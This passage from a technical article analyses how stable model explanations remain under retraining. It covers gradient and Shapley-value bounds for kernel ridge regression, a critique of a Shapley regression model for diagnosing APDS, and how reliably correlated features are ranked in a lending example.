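No prediction moves by more than δ. For the gradient, compare g at x and at a point z a distance t away:

|g(z) − g(x)| = |⟨g, k_z − k_x⟩| ≤ δ‖k_z − k_x‖

‖k_z − k_x‖² = 2 − 2exp(−t²/(2h²)) ≤ t²/h²

So g changes by at most δt/h over a distance t, and its gradient has length at most δ/h. With h = 0.1, a shift of norm δ = 0.01 moves predictions by at most 0.01 and gradients by at most 0.1. The gradient bound can't be lowered in general, because in one dimension the change g(x) = δ(x/h)exp(−x²/(2h²)) has norm δ and slope δ/h at x = 0.

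Liu and Li (2020), in *On the Estimation of Derivatives Using Plug-in KRR Estimators*, state a general version of this result for smooth kernels, in which any derivative of a function is at most its norm times a constant that depends only on the kernel. For the second derivative along one feature, the Gaussian kernel's constant is √3/h². This bound rules out the wave in the counterexample. The wave's second derivative reaches 1/ε³, or one million, so with h = 0.1 its norm must exceed 5,700. By the same norm ceiling as in the linear case, two ridge fits are never more than 19 apart in norm if outcomes lie between −6 and 6 and α = 0.1.

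The limit on curvature also restores a weak link between prediction stability and gradient stability. Suppose g stays between −η and η near x, and its second derivative along one feature is at most C. Then g(x + t) − g(x − t) differs from 2t·g′(x) by at most Ct², which gives

|g′(x)| ≤ η/t + Ct/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2η/C), where it equals √(2ηC). For two fits whose difference has norm 19, C is about 3,300. If their predictions agree to within η = 0.01, their slopes differ by at most 8.1. The predictions only need to agree at points within a distance of 0.0025 from x, so a test on ordinary applicants and their close neighbours would be enough. The bound is loose, and halving it requires predictions that agree four times as closely.

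### Retraining on new data

The one-example shift bound for linear ridge regression, 2L/(αn), also applies to the change in g, measured in its norm. Replacing one training example therefore moves any prediction by at most 2L/(αn) and any gradient by at most 2L/(αnh). Because every k_x has length 1, the loss has slope L = B(1 + 1/(2√α)) for outcomes between −B and B. With 10,000 loans, α = 0.1, B = 6 and h = 0.1, L is 15.5, so predictions move by at most 0.031 and gradients by at most 0.31.

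The variance ceiling carries over too. For fixed inputs and fresh noise of variance σ², Liu and Li give the variance of an estimated derivative as

σ²‖(K + λI)⁻¹∂k‖²

where ∂k lists the derivatives at x of the n kernel values k(x, xᵢ). As in the linear case, the variance of the fitted function along any direction of length 1 is at most σ²/(4λ). Taking a derivative corresponds to a dot product with a vector of length 1/h, so the variance of a derivative is at most σ²/(4λh²). In the example λ = αn = 1,000. If σ = 1, each component of the gradient has a standard deviation of at most 0.16, and each prediction at most 0.016.

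These bounds assume that the kernel and penalty stay fixed, but a lender who retrains will often choose both again. *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs* (Köhler and Christmann, 2021) allows the data, penalty and kernel to change together. It bounds the largest change in prediction by a sum of terms that shrink to zero as these three changes do. The theorem requires a loss with bounded slope, which excludes squared loss, and it covers predictions but not gradients. For a Gaussian kernel, the curvature argument above can turn the prediction bound into a looser bound on gradients, since each fit has bounded curvature under its own kernel.

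### Estimating the true gradient

Gradients can also be stable because they are accurate. If two fits each come within r of the true gradient, they are within 2r of each other. Liu and Li studied how quickly the derivatives of a KRR fit approach the true ones. For one feature and a true function of smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), they proved that with a suitable kernel the typical error in the k-th derivative falls at the rate

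(log n/n)^((s − k)/(2s + 1))

With s = 2, and ignoring the logarithm, a hundredfold increase in data divides the error in predictions by 6.3 but the error in slopes by only 2.5. A penalty of the same order achieves the best rate, up to the logarithm, for both predictions and derivatives, so an analyst need not tune it separately for explanations. Liu and Li also estimated the first three derivatives of two functions in simulations with 500 data points. In each case, one of the two KRR kernels they tried had the lowest median error among the methods compared.

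The replacement ceiling cannot explain this stability. For squared loss and a small α, it is roughly B/(α^1.5 n), which shrinks with more data only if α falls more slowly than n^(−2/3). Liu and Li's penalty falls faster, at about n^(−0.8) when s = 2, so the ceiling grows with n even though the actual errors shrink.

Their error rate is an average over inputs, whereas an explanation concerns one applicant. *Kernel Ridge Regression over Hölder Classes* (Hou and Li, 2026) considers kernels whose norms agree, up to constant factors, with a Sobolev norm, a standard measure of a function's smoothness. All such kernels achieve the best possible rate for the average squared error in derivatives, but some fail at a single input. Hou and Li took a well-behaved kernel and ruined the rate at a chosen point by changing the weight the kernel gives to each frequency by an arbitrarily small percentage.

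With two features and a true function of smoothness 2, for example, the worst-case bias in a component of the gradient does not go to zero as the penalty shrinks. The construction uses a different true function at each penalty level, so it does not show that the gradient fails to converge for any one function. For the Gaussian kernel, Hou and Li proved that if the bandwidth h shrinks at a suitable rate as n grows, the largest gradient error over all inputs falls at the best possible power of n, up to logarithmic factors. But shrinking h also loosens the δ/h limit on how far gradients can move.

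### Shapley values are averages of output differences

Shapley values do not have this problem, because they compare outputs at separate inputs instead of measuring a slope. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and a fixed background sample supplies the rest. The Shapley value of feature i is then a weighted average of the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). If each prediction changes by at most η, each v(S) also changes by at most η, so each difference, and therefore the Shapley value, changes by at most 2η.

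The wave in the counterexample can change a slope by 100, but it changes a Shapley value by at most 0.02. The factor of 2 is necessary because, with one feature and one background value, the Shapley value is the difference between two predictions, which can move in opposite directions. The bound also assumes that the background sample stays fixed. If retraining replaces a fraction q of it, the Shapley value can move by up to 2q times the range of the model's outputs in addition.

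The largest change η has to cover artificial inputs as well as real ones. In the example with two records of the same debt, explaining an applicant at (1, 1) against a background applicant at (−1, −1) uses the model's output at (1, −1). Two models can agree on every applicant in a test set but disagree at (1, −1).

### How the method removes features

In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) extend this argument to a family of methods that remove features and record how the output changes. They prove that, for d features, the Euclidean distance between the two models' attribution vectors is at most 2√d times the largest difference between their predictions. This bound holds for Shapley values and for leave-one-out attributions, which remove a single feature from the full set.

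How the method fills in missing features determines which inputs that largest difference covers. For fixed baseline values and interventional Shapley values, the maximum covers all possible inputs. Observational Shapley values fill in missing features from similar cases, so the maximum covers only inputs that can occur in the data.

Lin and colleagues tested this on two logistic regression models with four features, the first two of which were identical in the data. One model had coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the other 0, 5, 3 and 1. The models give the same probability for every real input, and their observational Shapley values were almost equal, but their interventional values could differ greatly. At the artificial input (1, −1, 0, 0), the first model gives a probability of 0.993 and the second 0.007. The observational method's advantage shrank when Lin and colleagues lowered the correlation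 between the first two features.

They also cover cases in which two models agree on only some inputs. Suppose the models differ by at most η within some region, a fraction Q of the filled-in inputs falls inside it, and no output exceeds B in size. Then v(S) changes by at most

ηQ + 2B(1 − Q)

With η = 0.01, Q = 0.9 and B = 1, the limit is 0.209. Almost all of it comes from the 10% of inputs outside the region.

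Lin and colleagues' guarantee for observational removal is weaker when the input changes and the model stays fixed, because the distribution of the missing features can change quickly as the present features change. Their proofs also assume that this distribution is known exactly. In practice an analyst has to estimate it, and a new estimate at each retraining could change the attributions even if the model stays the same. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative because the bounds depend on worst-case properties of the whole model.

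KRR avoids part of the difficulty with artificial inputs, because a shift of norm δ moves the prediction at every input by at most δ, whether or not such an input could occur. Interventional Shapley values with a fixed background are therefore stable too. But far from the data this stability comes from the kernel. If the two debt records have a correlation of 0.99, as before, the nearest of 10,000 loans to (1, −1) is typically about one unit away. With h = 0.1, that is ten bandwidths, and the kernel value is below 10⁻²⁰. Every fit therefore predicts almost exactly zero there, the average loss, regardless of how the two records relate to loss in the data.

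### Shapley values computed from the kernel

Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RKHS-SHAP*, showed how to compute Shapley values directly from a kernel model. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the function space of a kernel. They write the Shapley value of feature i for applicant x as the dot product ⟨f, φ⟩, where f is the fitted model and φ depends on the applicant, the feature and the background distribution, but not on f.

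This form gives a slightly tighter limit on how much retraining can change the Shapley value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change is at most δ‖φ‖. For interventional values under the Gaussian kernel, φ is a weighted average of differences between pairs of vectors. Each vector has length at most 1, and the dot product within each pair is never negative, so each difference, and therefore φ, has length at most √2. This reduces the limit from 2δ to √2·δ. The table applies the limits to the earlier example of the lender replacing one of 10,000 loans.

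| Bandwidth h | Largest change in a prediction | Largest change in a Shapley value | Largest change in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 3.1 |

The bandwidth h affects only the gradient column. A lender who uses a small h to capture fine detail can keep the same guarantee for Shapley values, but not for gradients.

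Chau and colleagues' own robustness theorem concerns a different change, in which the model stays fixed and the input moves. If each of d features moves by at most r, an interventional Shapley value changes by at most

2‖f‖√(1 − exp(−dr²/(2h²)))

With two features, h = 0.1 and r = 0.01, this is 0.2‖f‖. A larger ridge penalty reduces ‖f‖ and so tightens the limit.

They also propose a penalty on the squared Shapley values of a chosen feature. In a simulation with five features, they applied it to the most influential one and then added noise to that feature in the test data. With the penalty, prediction errors grew less as the noise increased, but they were larger when there was no noise.

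Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, object that RKHS-SHAP still only approximates Shapley values, because there are too many feature sets to evaluate them all. Their alternative, PKeX-Shapley, is exact for kernels that are a product of one factor per feature, including the Gaussian. It removes a feature by setting its factor to 1, so it needs no background sample. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) presents a faster method that computes the same attributions to a chosen tolerance. On KRR models with 1,000 features, PKeX-Shapley took 79 seconds per input, and with 2,000 or more it did not finish within 300 seconds. QuadraSHAP took 0.3 seconds with 5,000 features on the same processor.

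The limit of 2η does not apply to these attributions, because setting a factor to 1 does not average the model's predictions. For the Gaussian kernel, it amounts to integrating f over all values of the removed feature and dividing by h√(2π), so small changes in prediction add up across the feature's range. Suppose a model has one feature, with h = 0.1, and retraining raises its predictions by 0.01 everywhere between −3 and 3. The output with the feature removed rises by about 0.24, and the attribution for an applicant in that range falls by about 0.23, more than ten times the 2η limit of 0.02. If the model has two features and its predictions rise by 0.01 wherever both are between −3 and 3, the output with both removed rises by about 5.7.

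The ridge penalty bounds these attributions because it limits the coefficients. The formula a = (K + λI)⁻¹y implies that the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most B/α, and no attribution can be larger than that sum. In the lender's example the bound is 60, ten times the largest possible outcome.

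## Shapley regression for a rare immune disorder

Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support*, built a model whose coefficients are themselves Shapley values, whereas with a kernel model an analyst computes Shapley values after fitting the model. A ridge penalty on the coefficients therefore acts directly on the explanation, and they argue that this guarantees a stable explanation.

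The Shapley regression model was designed to detect activated PI3Kδ syndrome (APDS), a genetic immune disorder that affects an estimated one or two people per million. Its symptoms include recurrent infections and swollen lymph nodes, which also occur in more common conditions, so diagnosis often comes late. The data come from the records of 222 patients in the immunology department of the Necker hospital in France, 29 with APDS and 193 without. Software searched the clinical notes for symptoms, signs and other findings, known as phenotypes, and found 2,563 of them. Each patient is represented by 2,563 yes-or-no values, one for each phenotype.

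### Coefficients that are Shapley indices

Logistic regression models the log-odds of a disease, log(p/(1 − p)), as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the features. Shapley regression adds terms for groups of features:

log-odds = b + Σ I(A)φ_A(x)

The sum runs over groups A, each with a coefficient I(A) and a basis function

φ_A(x) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |T|) / (|A| − |T| + 1) · min(xᵢ : i in T)

where T runs over the non-empty subsets of A. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, had used this kind of model to approximate the Shapley values of another model that was already trained. Alsaidi and colleagues fit it to the diagnoses themselves.

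They keep only single features and pairs. For a single feature, the basis function is xᵢ. For a pair it is

φᵢⱼ(x) = min(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (xᵢ + xⱼ)/2 = −|xᵢ − xⱼ|/2

With yes-or-no features, this equals −½ if the patient has exactly one of the two phenotypes and 0 if they have both or neither.

Suppose there were only two phenotypes, with I₁ = 2, I₂ = 1 and I₁₂ = 0.5. Having only the first raises the log-odds by 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, having only the second raises them by 0.75, and having both raises them by 3. Together they add I₁₂ = 0.5 more than the sum of their separate effects. The first phenotype adds 1.75 if it enters first and 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 if it enters second. The average is 2, so I₁ is the first phenotype's Shapley value. A positive interaction means two phenotypes strengthen each other as evidence, and a negative one means they overlap.

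The 2,563 phenotypes form 3,283,203 pairs, so there are 3,285,766 coefficients, or about 14,800 per patient. The single-feature coefficients, or main effects, are Shapley values for a patient who has all 2,563 phenotypes, compared with a patient who has none. They describe the model as a whole, not any real patient.

### Accuracy on the hospital data

Alsaidi and colleagues tested the model with five-fold cross-validation, each time training on four fifths of the patients and testing on the rest. They tuned the settings within each training set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the five folds. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of APDS patients detected) and specificity (the share of controls correctly identified).

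| Model | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley regression | 0.941 ± 0.064 | 0.933 ± 0.133 | 0.948 ± 0.046 | 0.982 ± 0.019 |
| Neural network | 0.916 ± 0.057 | 0.893 ± 0.088 | 0.938 ± 0.053 | 0.988 ± 0.012 |
| Logistic regression | 0.907 ± 0.063 | 0.860 ± 0.127 | 0.953 ± 0.050 | 0.985 ± 0.013 |
| XGBoost | 0.884 ± 0.081 | 0.793 ± 0.163 | 0.974 ± 0.001 | 0.914 ± 0.061 |
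| Random forest | 0.804 ± 0.052 | 0.613 ± 0.113 | 0.995 ± 0.010 | 0.962 ± 0.043 |

Shapley regression had the highest balanced accuracy, but its lead of 0.034 over logistic regression is about half the standard deviation between folds. It detected about 27 of the 29 APDS cases, compared with about 25 for logistic regression, and raised about one more false alarm. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was slightly higher for logistic regression. The pair terms may help, but 29 cases are too few to tell.

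A clinical expert judged that 18 of the 20 phenotypes with the largest positive main effects were known signs of APDS. One of the other two was tetanus, which appeared in the notes because they recorded vaccinations.

### The argument for a hard ceiling

Alsaidi and colleagues conclude from their Proposition 1 that ridge regression imposes "a hard ceiling on the instability of every individual interaction explanation". Here ŵ denotes the fitted coefficients and w* the true ones.

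The proof starts from the fact that every index is a coefficient, so an error in an index is an error in that coefficient. This is correct, and it is an advantage of the model, since the indices can be read from the fit without sampling or approximation. The proof then uses the fact that no entry of a vector can be larger in absolute value than the vector's norm, so if ‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ ε, every index is within ε of its true value. This is also correct, and it is all that the proposition formally states.

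Alsaidi and colleagues extend this argument to ridge regression by writing that the penalty constrains ‖ŵ − w*‖. The penalty actually limits ‖ŵ‖, the distance from the fitted coefficients to zero, and the true coefficients w* do not appear in the objective.

The difference matters because shrinkage bias under a strong penalty can move the fitted coefficients ŵ away from the true coefficients w*. The average logistic loss is log 2 when every coefficient and the intercept are zero, so comparing the fit with zero, as in linear ridge regression, shows that ‖ŵ‖ is at most R = √(2 log 2/α), or about 1.18/√α. The error ‖ŵ − w*‖ therefore lies between ‖w*‖ − R and ‖w*‖ + R. If ‖w*‖ = 5 and α = 1, the error is at least 3.8, and increasing α raises this lower bound. The upper bound depends on ‖w*‖, which is unknown.

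With 3.29 million coefficients and 222 patients, the data cannot determine the true coefficients. Shao and Deng's *Estimation in high-dimensional linear models with deterministic design matrices* (2012) shows that when coefficients outnumber examples and the inputs are fixed, ridge regression estimates only the projection of the true vector onto the directions that the examples span. Their result is for linear regression, but the same problem arises in logistic regression, because the diagnoses depend on the coefficients only through each patient's log-odds. *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* (2012) calls the resulting error projection bias and adds it to the bias from shrinkage. A smaller penalty does not remove projection bias. *Optimal Bias-Correction and Valid Inference in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (2024) finds that part of the bias cannot be corrected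 without further assumptions, such as that most true coefficients are zero.

The paper dates from May 2026, and no correction or published reply seems to have appeared by early December.

### A ceiling on movement instead

The penalty does limit how far the coefficients move when one patient changes, by the one-example shift bound 2L/(αn). For logistic regression, L is the greatest length B of any patient's list of basis-function values, because the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the log-odds is never more than 1. *Differentially Private Generalized Linear Models Revisited* (2022) writes the bound in this form, with the length of the features as a separate factor. Since every index is a coefficient, the sound part of the original proof now gives a valid result: replacing one patient moves every Shapley value and every interaction index by at most

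2B/(αn)

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) proves the same bound for regularised logistic regression with features of length at most 1. The paper uses the bound to determine how much random noise to add to the coefficients so that they reveal little about any one person. Its proof shows that the coefficients move by at most 1/α times the largest gradient of the change in the objective, which gives a tighter bound when only a diagnosis changes. If a patient's predicted probability of APDS is p and φ is the patient's list of basis-function values, the gradient of the loss is (p − 1)φ with APDS and pφ without it. These gradients differ by φ for any p, so changing one label moves the coefficients by at most B/(αn), half the limit for replacing a patient.

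This version holds for any dataset and requires no assumption about the true coefficients. But it covers only one change at a time, with the phenotypes and penalty unchanged. It also assumes that the intercept is fixed or penalised, because a free intercept adds another term. The five models in the hospital study don't meet these conditions, because each left out a different fifth of the patients and was tuned separately.

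The bound also requires a squared norm. In their main text, Alsaidi and colleagues add λ‖I‖ to the total loss, without a square, while their appendix adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss, so the appendix's λ is α. The proof needs strong convexity, a minimum upward curvature in every direction. *Stability, Regularization, and Convex Problems* (Sutherland, 2023) shows that the squared norm has this property. The plain norm lacks it because it grows linearly along any line out from zero. For example, if two points on such a line, on the same side of zero, have norms 1 and 3, their midpoint has norm 2, exactly the average. The squared norm at the midpoint is 4, which is below 5, the average of 1 and 9.

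Alsaidi and colleagues write that ridge makes the loss strictly convex, but strict convexity is too weak for the bound. The function w⁴ is strictly convex, yet adding the small slope 0.004w moves its minimum by 0.1, or 25 times the slope, and this ratio grows without limit as the slope shrinks. The same slope moves the minimum of ½w² by only 0.004. Logistic loss is nearly flat for patients the model classifies very confidently, so the curvature has to come from the penalty.

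The missing square is probably a slip in notation, because Alsaidi and colleagues measure the penalty in their stability experiment by C, which in scikit-learn is the inverse strength of a squared penalty, equal to 1/(αn). A lemma in their appendix limits the change in loss after replacing one patient to L²/(αn), but Zhang derives 2L²/(αn) for the same setting in *Stability, regularization, and generalization*. The smaller constant applies to removing a patient, and the main text has the correct constant for replacing one.

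### The ceiling for a patient with 50 phenotypes

In terms of C, the limit on any index is 2BC when one patient is replaced and BC when one diagnosis changes. Suppose that no patient has more than 50 phenotypes. A patient with 50 has 50 main-effect terms equal to 1. There are also 50 × 2,513 = 125,650 pairs in which the patient has exactly one of the two phenotypes, and each adds ¼ to the squared length. So

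B = √(50 + 125,650/4) = 177

Without the pair terms, B would be √50 = 7.1. Adding them makes the ceiling 25 times higher.

Replacing one patient can therefore change an index by up to 355C. With scikit-learn's default of C = 1, that limit is 355. The index is on a log-odds scale, where an increase of 5 is enough to raise a probability from 7.6% to 92%.

A stronger penalty lowers the ceiling, but it shrinks the coefficients as well. At the minimum of the ridge objective, every coefficient satisfies

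Î(A) = C · Σ (residual of patient p) × φ_A(x_p)

where the residual is the diagnosis (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. APDS patients have residuals between 0 and 1, and controls have residuals between −1 and 0. With a free intercept, the residuals sum to zero, so the positive ones add up to at most 29 and the negative ones to at least −29. Every main effect therefore lies between −29C and 29C, and every interaction between −14.5C and 14.5C.

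The upper bound on how far one patient can move a main effect is thus 12 times the largest value any main effect can take. Both quantities are proportional to C, so this ratio holds at every penalty strength. The repaired proposition is correct but provides no useful information about any single index in this study.

The ceiling is so loose for a single coefficient because it limits the length of the whole change, across 3.29 million coefficients, and allows all of that change to fall on one of them. Under a very strong penalty, changing one diagnosis moves the coefficients by roughly C times that patient's basis-function values. For the patient with 50 phenotypes, the length of this change is about 177C, so the ceiling on the whole vector is nearly tight. But no main effect moves by more than about C, and no interaction by more than about C/2.

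### What the experiments measure

Alsaidi and colleagues present two pieces of evidence that the explanations are stable. In one, they fitted the model to random data, changed a single label, and measured the distance between the old and new coefficients. By default, their simulations used 100 examples and ten features, with each label decided by a coin flip. The distance grew in proportion to C when the penalty was strong and levelled off around C = 1.5.

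The random-label experiment supports the repaired claim but not the original claim about distance from the truth, because it measures movement after a one-example change. With random labels, all the true coefficients are zero, so distance to the truth equals distance to zero. This is the only case in which the faulty step in the proof would hold. The setting is also much easier than the hospital data, because B is at most 3.5 with ten features and all their pairs, compared with 177 for a patient with 50 phenotypes.

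The other piece of evidence is a table of results on nine benchmark datasets, which Alsaidi and colleagues cite as illustrating the ceiling on the variance of every interaction index. The table contains no indices. Its stability column gives the standard deviation of the model's accuracy over 50 bootstrap resamples, which are new samples drawn from the data with replacement. That is a measure of prediction stability, and ridge hardly changed it:

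| Dataset | No penalty | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Covid | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Diabetes | 0.0231 | 0.0241 |
| Mammographic | 0.0242 | 0.0264 |
| Synthetic pairs | 0.0231 | 0.0224 |
| Raisin | 0.0195 | 0.0211 |
| Rice | 0.0071 | 0.0075 |
| Skin | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Transfusion | 0.0230 | 0.0230 |

The spread was larger with ridge on four datasets, smaller on one and the same on four. Each figure is for the group size that gave the smallest spread, so the two columns often compare models with different group sizes. For diabetes, the model without a penalty used groups of up to two features, while the ridge model used groups of up to five. The choice of test cases alone could also produce variation of this size. For a fixed model with 77% accuracy, resampling 300 test cases gives a standard deviation in accuracy of about 0.024.

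Ridge made a clearer difference when Alsaidi and colleagues added random noise to the test inputs. Again at the best group sizes, accuracy under noise was 0.852 with ridge and 0.790 without a penalty on the raisin data, and 0.917 and 0.872 respectively on the rice data. Accuracy was slightly lower with ridge on the mammographic, transfusion and synthetic data. These tests changed the inputs but not the model, so they don't show whether explanations stay stable when the model is retrained.

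### A filter that tests for something else

For the hospital data, Alsaidi and colleagues published a heatmap of interactions between 30 phenotypes, including only those whose coefficients were non-zero in at least 70% of folds. With five folds, that means at least four.

This filter would be informative with the Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, but ridge regression rarely does this. By the formula for Î(A), a pair's coefficient is zero only if its terms cancel exactly or if φᵢⱼ is zero for every training patient, meaning that no patient has one phenotype without the other. In practice, the filter removes pairs of phenotypes that always occur together. An interaction can pass even if its coefficient is +0.1 in three folds and −0.1 in two.

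Shao and Deng get zeros from ridge regression by setting every coefficient below a threshold to zero. A similar threshold would make the 70% rule meaningful. The five models could also provide a direct measure of explanation stability, such as the share of folds in which each interaction has the same sign. Even that would be a mild test, since any two of the training sets share about three quarters of their patients.

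### The choice of basis

The same family of models can be written with simpler pair terms:

log-odds = b + Σ mᵢxᵢ + Σ Iᵢⱼ min(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In this product basis, named because min(xᵢ, xⱼ) equals xᵢxⱼ for yes-or-no features, mᵢ is the effect of phenotype i in a patient who has no others. The interactions are the same as before, and the Shapley value is

Iᵢ = mᵢ + ½ Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ

*CHOQOLATE* (2026), which uses a similar pairwise model inside a neural network, gives the same rule, adding half of each pair weight to a feature's own weight. The appendix of Alsaidi and colleagues gives a different conversion, which would divide mᵢ by 2,563. It takes weights that Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch apply to differences in model output and mistakenly applies them to the coefficients of the product basis. The basis functions in the main text are correct, so the error does not affect the fitted model.

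Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, note that such conversions are linear and lose no information. An analyst could therefore fit the model without a penalty in either basis and get the same predictions. The choice of basis matters with a ridge penalty, because a linear conversion generally changes a vector's length. Suppose retraining adds 0.01 to each of a phenotype's 2,562 pair coefficients in the product basis and leaves mᵢ unchanged. The change has length 0.51, but it moves the Shapley value by ½ × 2,562 × 0.01 = 12.8, 25 times as much.

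In the product basis, a patient with 50 phenotypes has 50 single terms and 1,225 pair terms equal to 1, so B is √1,275 = 35.7. The table shows the resulting ceilings when one patient is replaced. It includes the Shapley value of a phenotype for one patient with 50 phenotypes, relative to a patient with none. In the Shapley basis, this value equals Iᵢ minus half the sum of phenotype i's interactions with the 2,513 phenotypes the patient lacks.

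| Attribution | Fitted in the Shapley basis | Fitted in the product basis |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction index | 355C | 71C |
| Shapley value for the whole model | 355C | 1,810C |
| Shapley value for one patient | 8,900C | 260C |

None of these limits is tight, but they show that the limit for the penalised coefficients can be much lower than the limit for other attributions derived from them. The Shapley basis has a lower limit than the product basis for the global main effects that Alsaidi and colleagues report, but its limit is 34 times higher for explaining one patient's prediction.

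The basis also changes the explanation itself. For yes-or-no features, |xᵢ − xⱼ| equals xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ. Substituting this into the formula for the fitted coefficients in the Shapley basis gives

Îᵢⱼ = −(Îᵢ + Îⱼ)/2 + C · (sum of residuals of patients with both phenotypes)

If no training patient has both phenotypes, the last term is zero. Two phenotypes with main effects of 0.2 and 0.1 then get an interaction of −0.15. Alsaidi and colleagues would read this as overlapping evidence, although the data contain no information about the combination. In the product basis, the fitted interaction is only C times the sum of residuals, so it is zero for such a pair.

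This may explain part of the published heatmap. Five phenotypes that strongly indicate APDS, including an enlarged spleen and a low lymphocyte count, had mostly negative interactions with the others. Alsaidi and colleagues take this to mean that the five are so informative that further findings add little. Pleural effusion and allergy had main effects that counted against APDS, and both had strong positive interactions with phenotypes not usually linked to the disease. The term −(Îᵢ + Îⱼ)/2 tends to produce both patterns, regardless of the biology. Many of the 30 phenotypes in the heatmap probably occur together, so the residual term also contributes. Refitting the model in the product basis would show which interactions remain.

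## Rankings of correlated features

A lender that must name the main reason for a refusal needs the order of the attributions, not their exact sizes. Limiting how far the coefficients can move does not guarantee that order. If two coefficients are 0.9701 and 0.9700, lowering the first by 0.0002 reverses them. Moving the coefficient vector by a distance r changes the gap between two coefficients by at most √2·r, so their order is certain to stay the same only if the gap was larger than that. The bounds derived so far limit r, but none sets a minimum for the gap, and ridge regression often makes the gap smaller.

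In the example with two records of the same debt, the average gap at α = 0.1 is 0.036, regardless of the number of loans. To protect a gap of that size, the replacement ceiling, 2L/(αn), has to fall below 0.026, which takes about 137,000 loans. Even then, the guarantee covers the replacement of only one loan.

### The chance of a reversed ranking

The true coefficients in that example are 1.2 for the form's figure and 0.8 for the bureau's, so the correct ranking puts the form first. The gap between the fitted coefficients depends only on the direction (1, −1)/√2, along which XᵀX has eigenvalue 1. Ridge regression therefore multiplies the least-squares gap by 1/(1 + λ) in every sample, which gives

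average gap = 0.4/(1 + λ)

standard deviation of the gap = √2/(1 + λ)

The factor 1/(1 + λ) cancels when we divide the average gap by its standard deviation, so the average gap is 0.28 standard deviations at every penalty. With normally distributed noise, the probability of a negative gap is Φ(−0.28) = 0.39, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| λ | Average gap | Standard deviation of gap | Chance of reversed ranking | Chance of negative bureau coefficient |
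|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 39% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.129 | 39% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.0140 | 39% | below 10⁻³⁰ |

Two fits to separate sets of outcomes rank the two features differently with probability 2 × 0.39 × 0.61, or 48%. Ranking the features by the absolute size of their coefficients gives the same results, because the sum of the two coefficients is about 20 standard deviations above zero and so is practically never negative.

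The penalty does make the sign of the weaker coefficient more stable. Each coefficient is half the sum plus or minus half the gap, and the penalty shrinks the gap much faster than the sum. The bureau's average coefficient is 0.8/0.71 = 1.13 standard deviations above zero under least squares and 0.934/0.080 = 11.7 at λ = 10.

A stable sign can still be wrong. If the true coefficients were 2.4 and −0.4, which have the same sum as before, least squares would give the bureau's figure the wrong sign in 29% of samples. Ridge regression with λ = 10 would give it an average coefficient of +0.82, again with a standard deviation of 0.080, so its sign would be wrong in practically every sample.

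More data makes the ranking more reliable. If the correlation stays at 0.99, the ratio of the gap to its standard deviation grows with √n. Reducing the chance of a reversal to 5% takes about 3,400 loans, with or without a penalty.

### When the penalty changes the order

The cancellation is exact because standardised features have equal variances, which makes (1, −1)/√2 an eigenvector for any correlation. It is also exact for the gap between any two features in a larger standardised set if every pair has the same correlation. In other cases, the penalty can make a reversal more or less likely.

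Suppose the lender adds the loan amount as a third feature, with a correlation of 0.50 with the form's figure and 0.45 with the bureau's. Least squares now reverses the ranking of the two debt records in 40% of samples. Ridge with λ = 10 reverses it in 31% of samples if the true coefficient on loan amount is 1, but in 64% if it is −1. The penalty shrinks the coefficient on loan amount, and the form's figure absorbs more of the missing effect than the bureau's because it is more closely correlated with loan amount.

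The choice of units can also determine the ranking, even when the ranking is very stable across samples. Suppose the lender uses only the two debt records, unstandardised, and the bureau's figure has twice the standard deviation of the form's. The penalty is then lighter on the bureau's figure. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation makes the two comparable. At λ = 10 the scaled coefficients average 0.50 for the form and 1.46 for the bureau, and fewer than one sample in 100,000 gives the correct order. If the form's figure has the larger standard deviation instead, nearly every sample gives the correct order.

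Ridge regression can change the ranking for individual applicants even when the features are standardised. For an applicant whose debt is 1.1 according to the form and 0.9 according to the bureau, the true attributions are 1.32 and 0.72. Least squares reverses their order in 34% of samples, and ridge with λ = 10 does so in 4%. If the form shows 0.9 and the bureau 1.1, the true attributions are 1.08 and 0.88, and the order is reversed in 44% of samples with least squares and 88% with ridge. The penalty makes the two coefficients nearly equal, so the record with the larger value usually gets the larger attribution.

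### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a general limit on rankings of correlated features. They write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful to model f if it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
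- It is complete if it places one of every two features above the other, with no ties.

The premise, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model f has φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and another model f′ has φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). Suppose a ranking were complete, stable and faithful. Since it is complete, it places one of the two features first, say j. Since it is stable, it also places j first for f′. But faithfulness to f′ requires k to come first, which is a contradiction.

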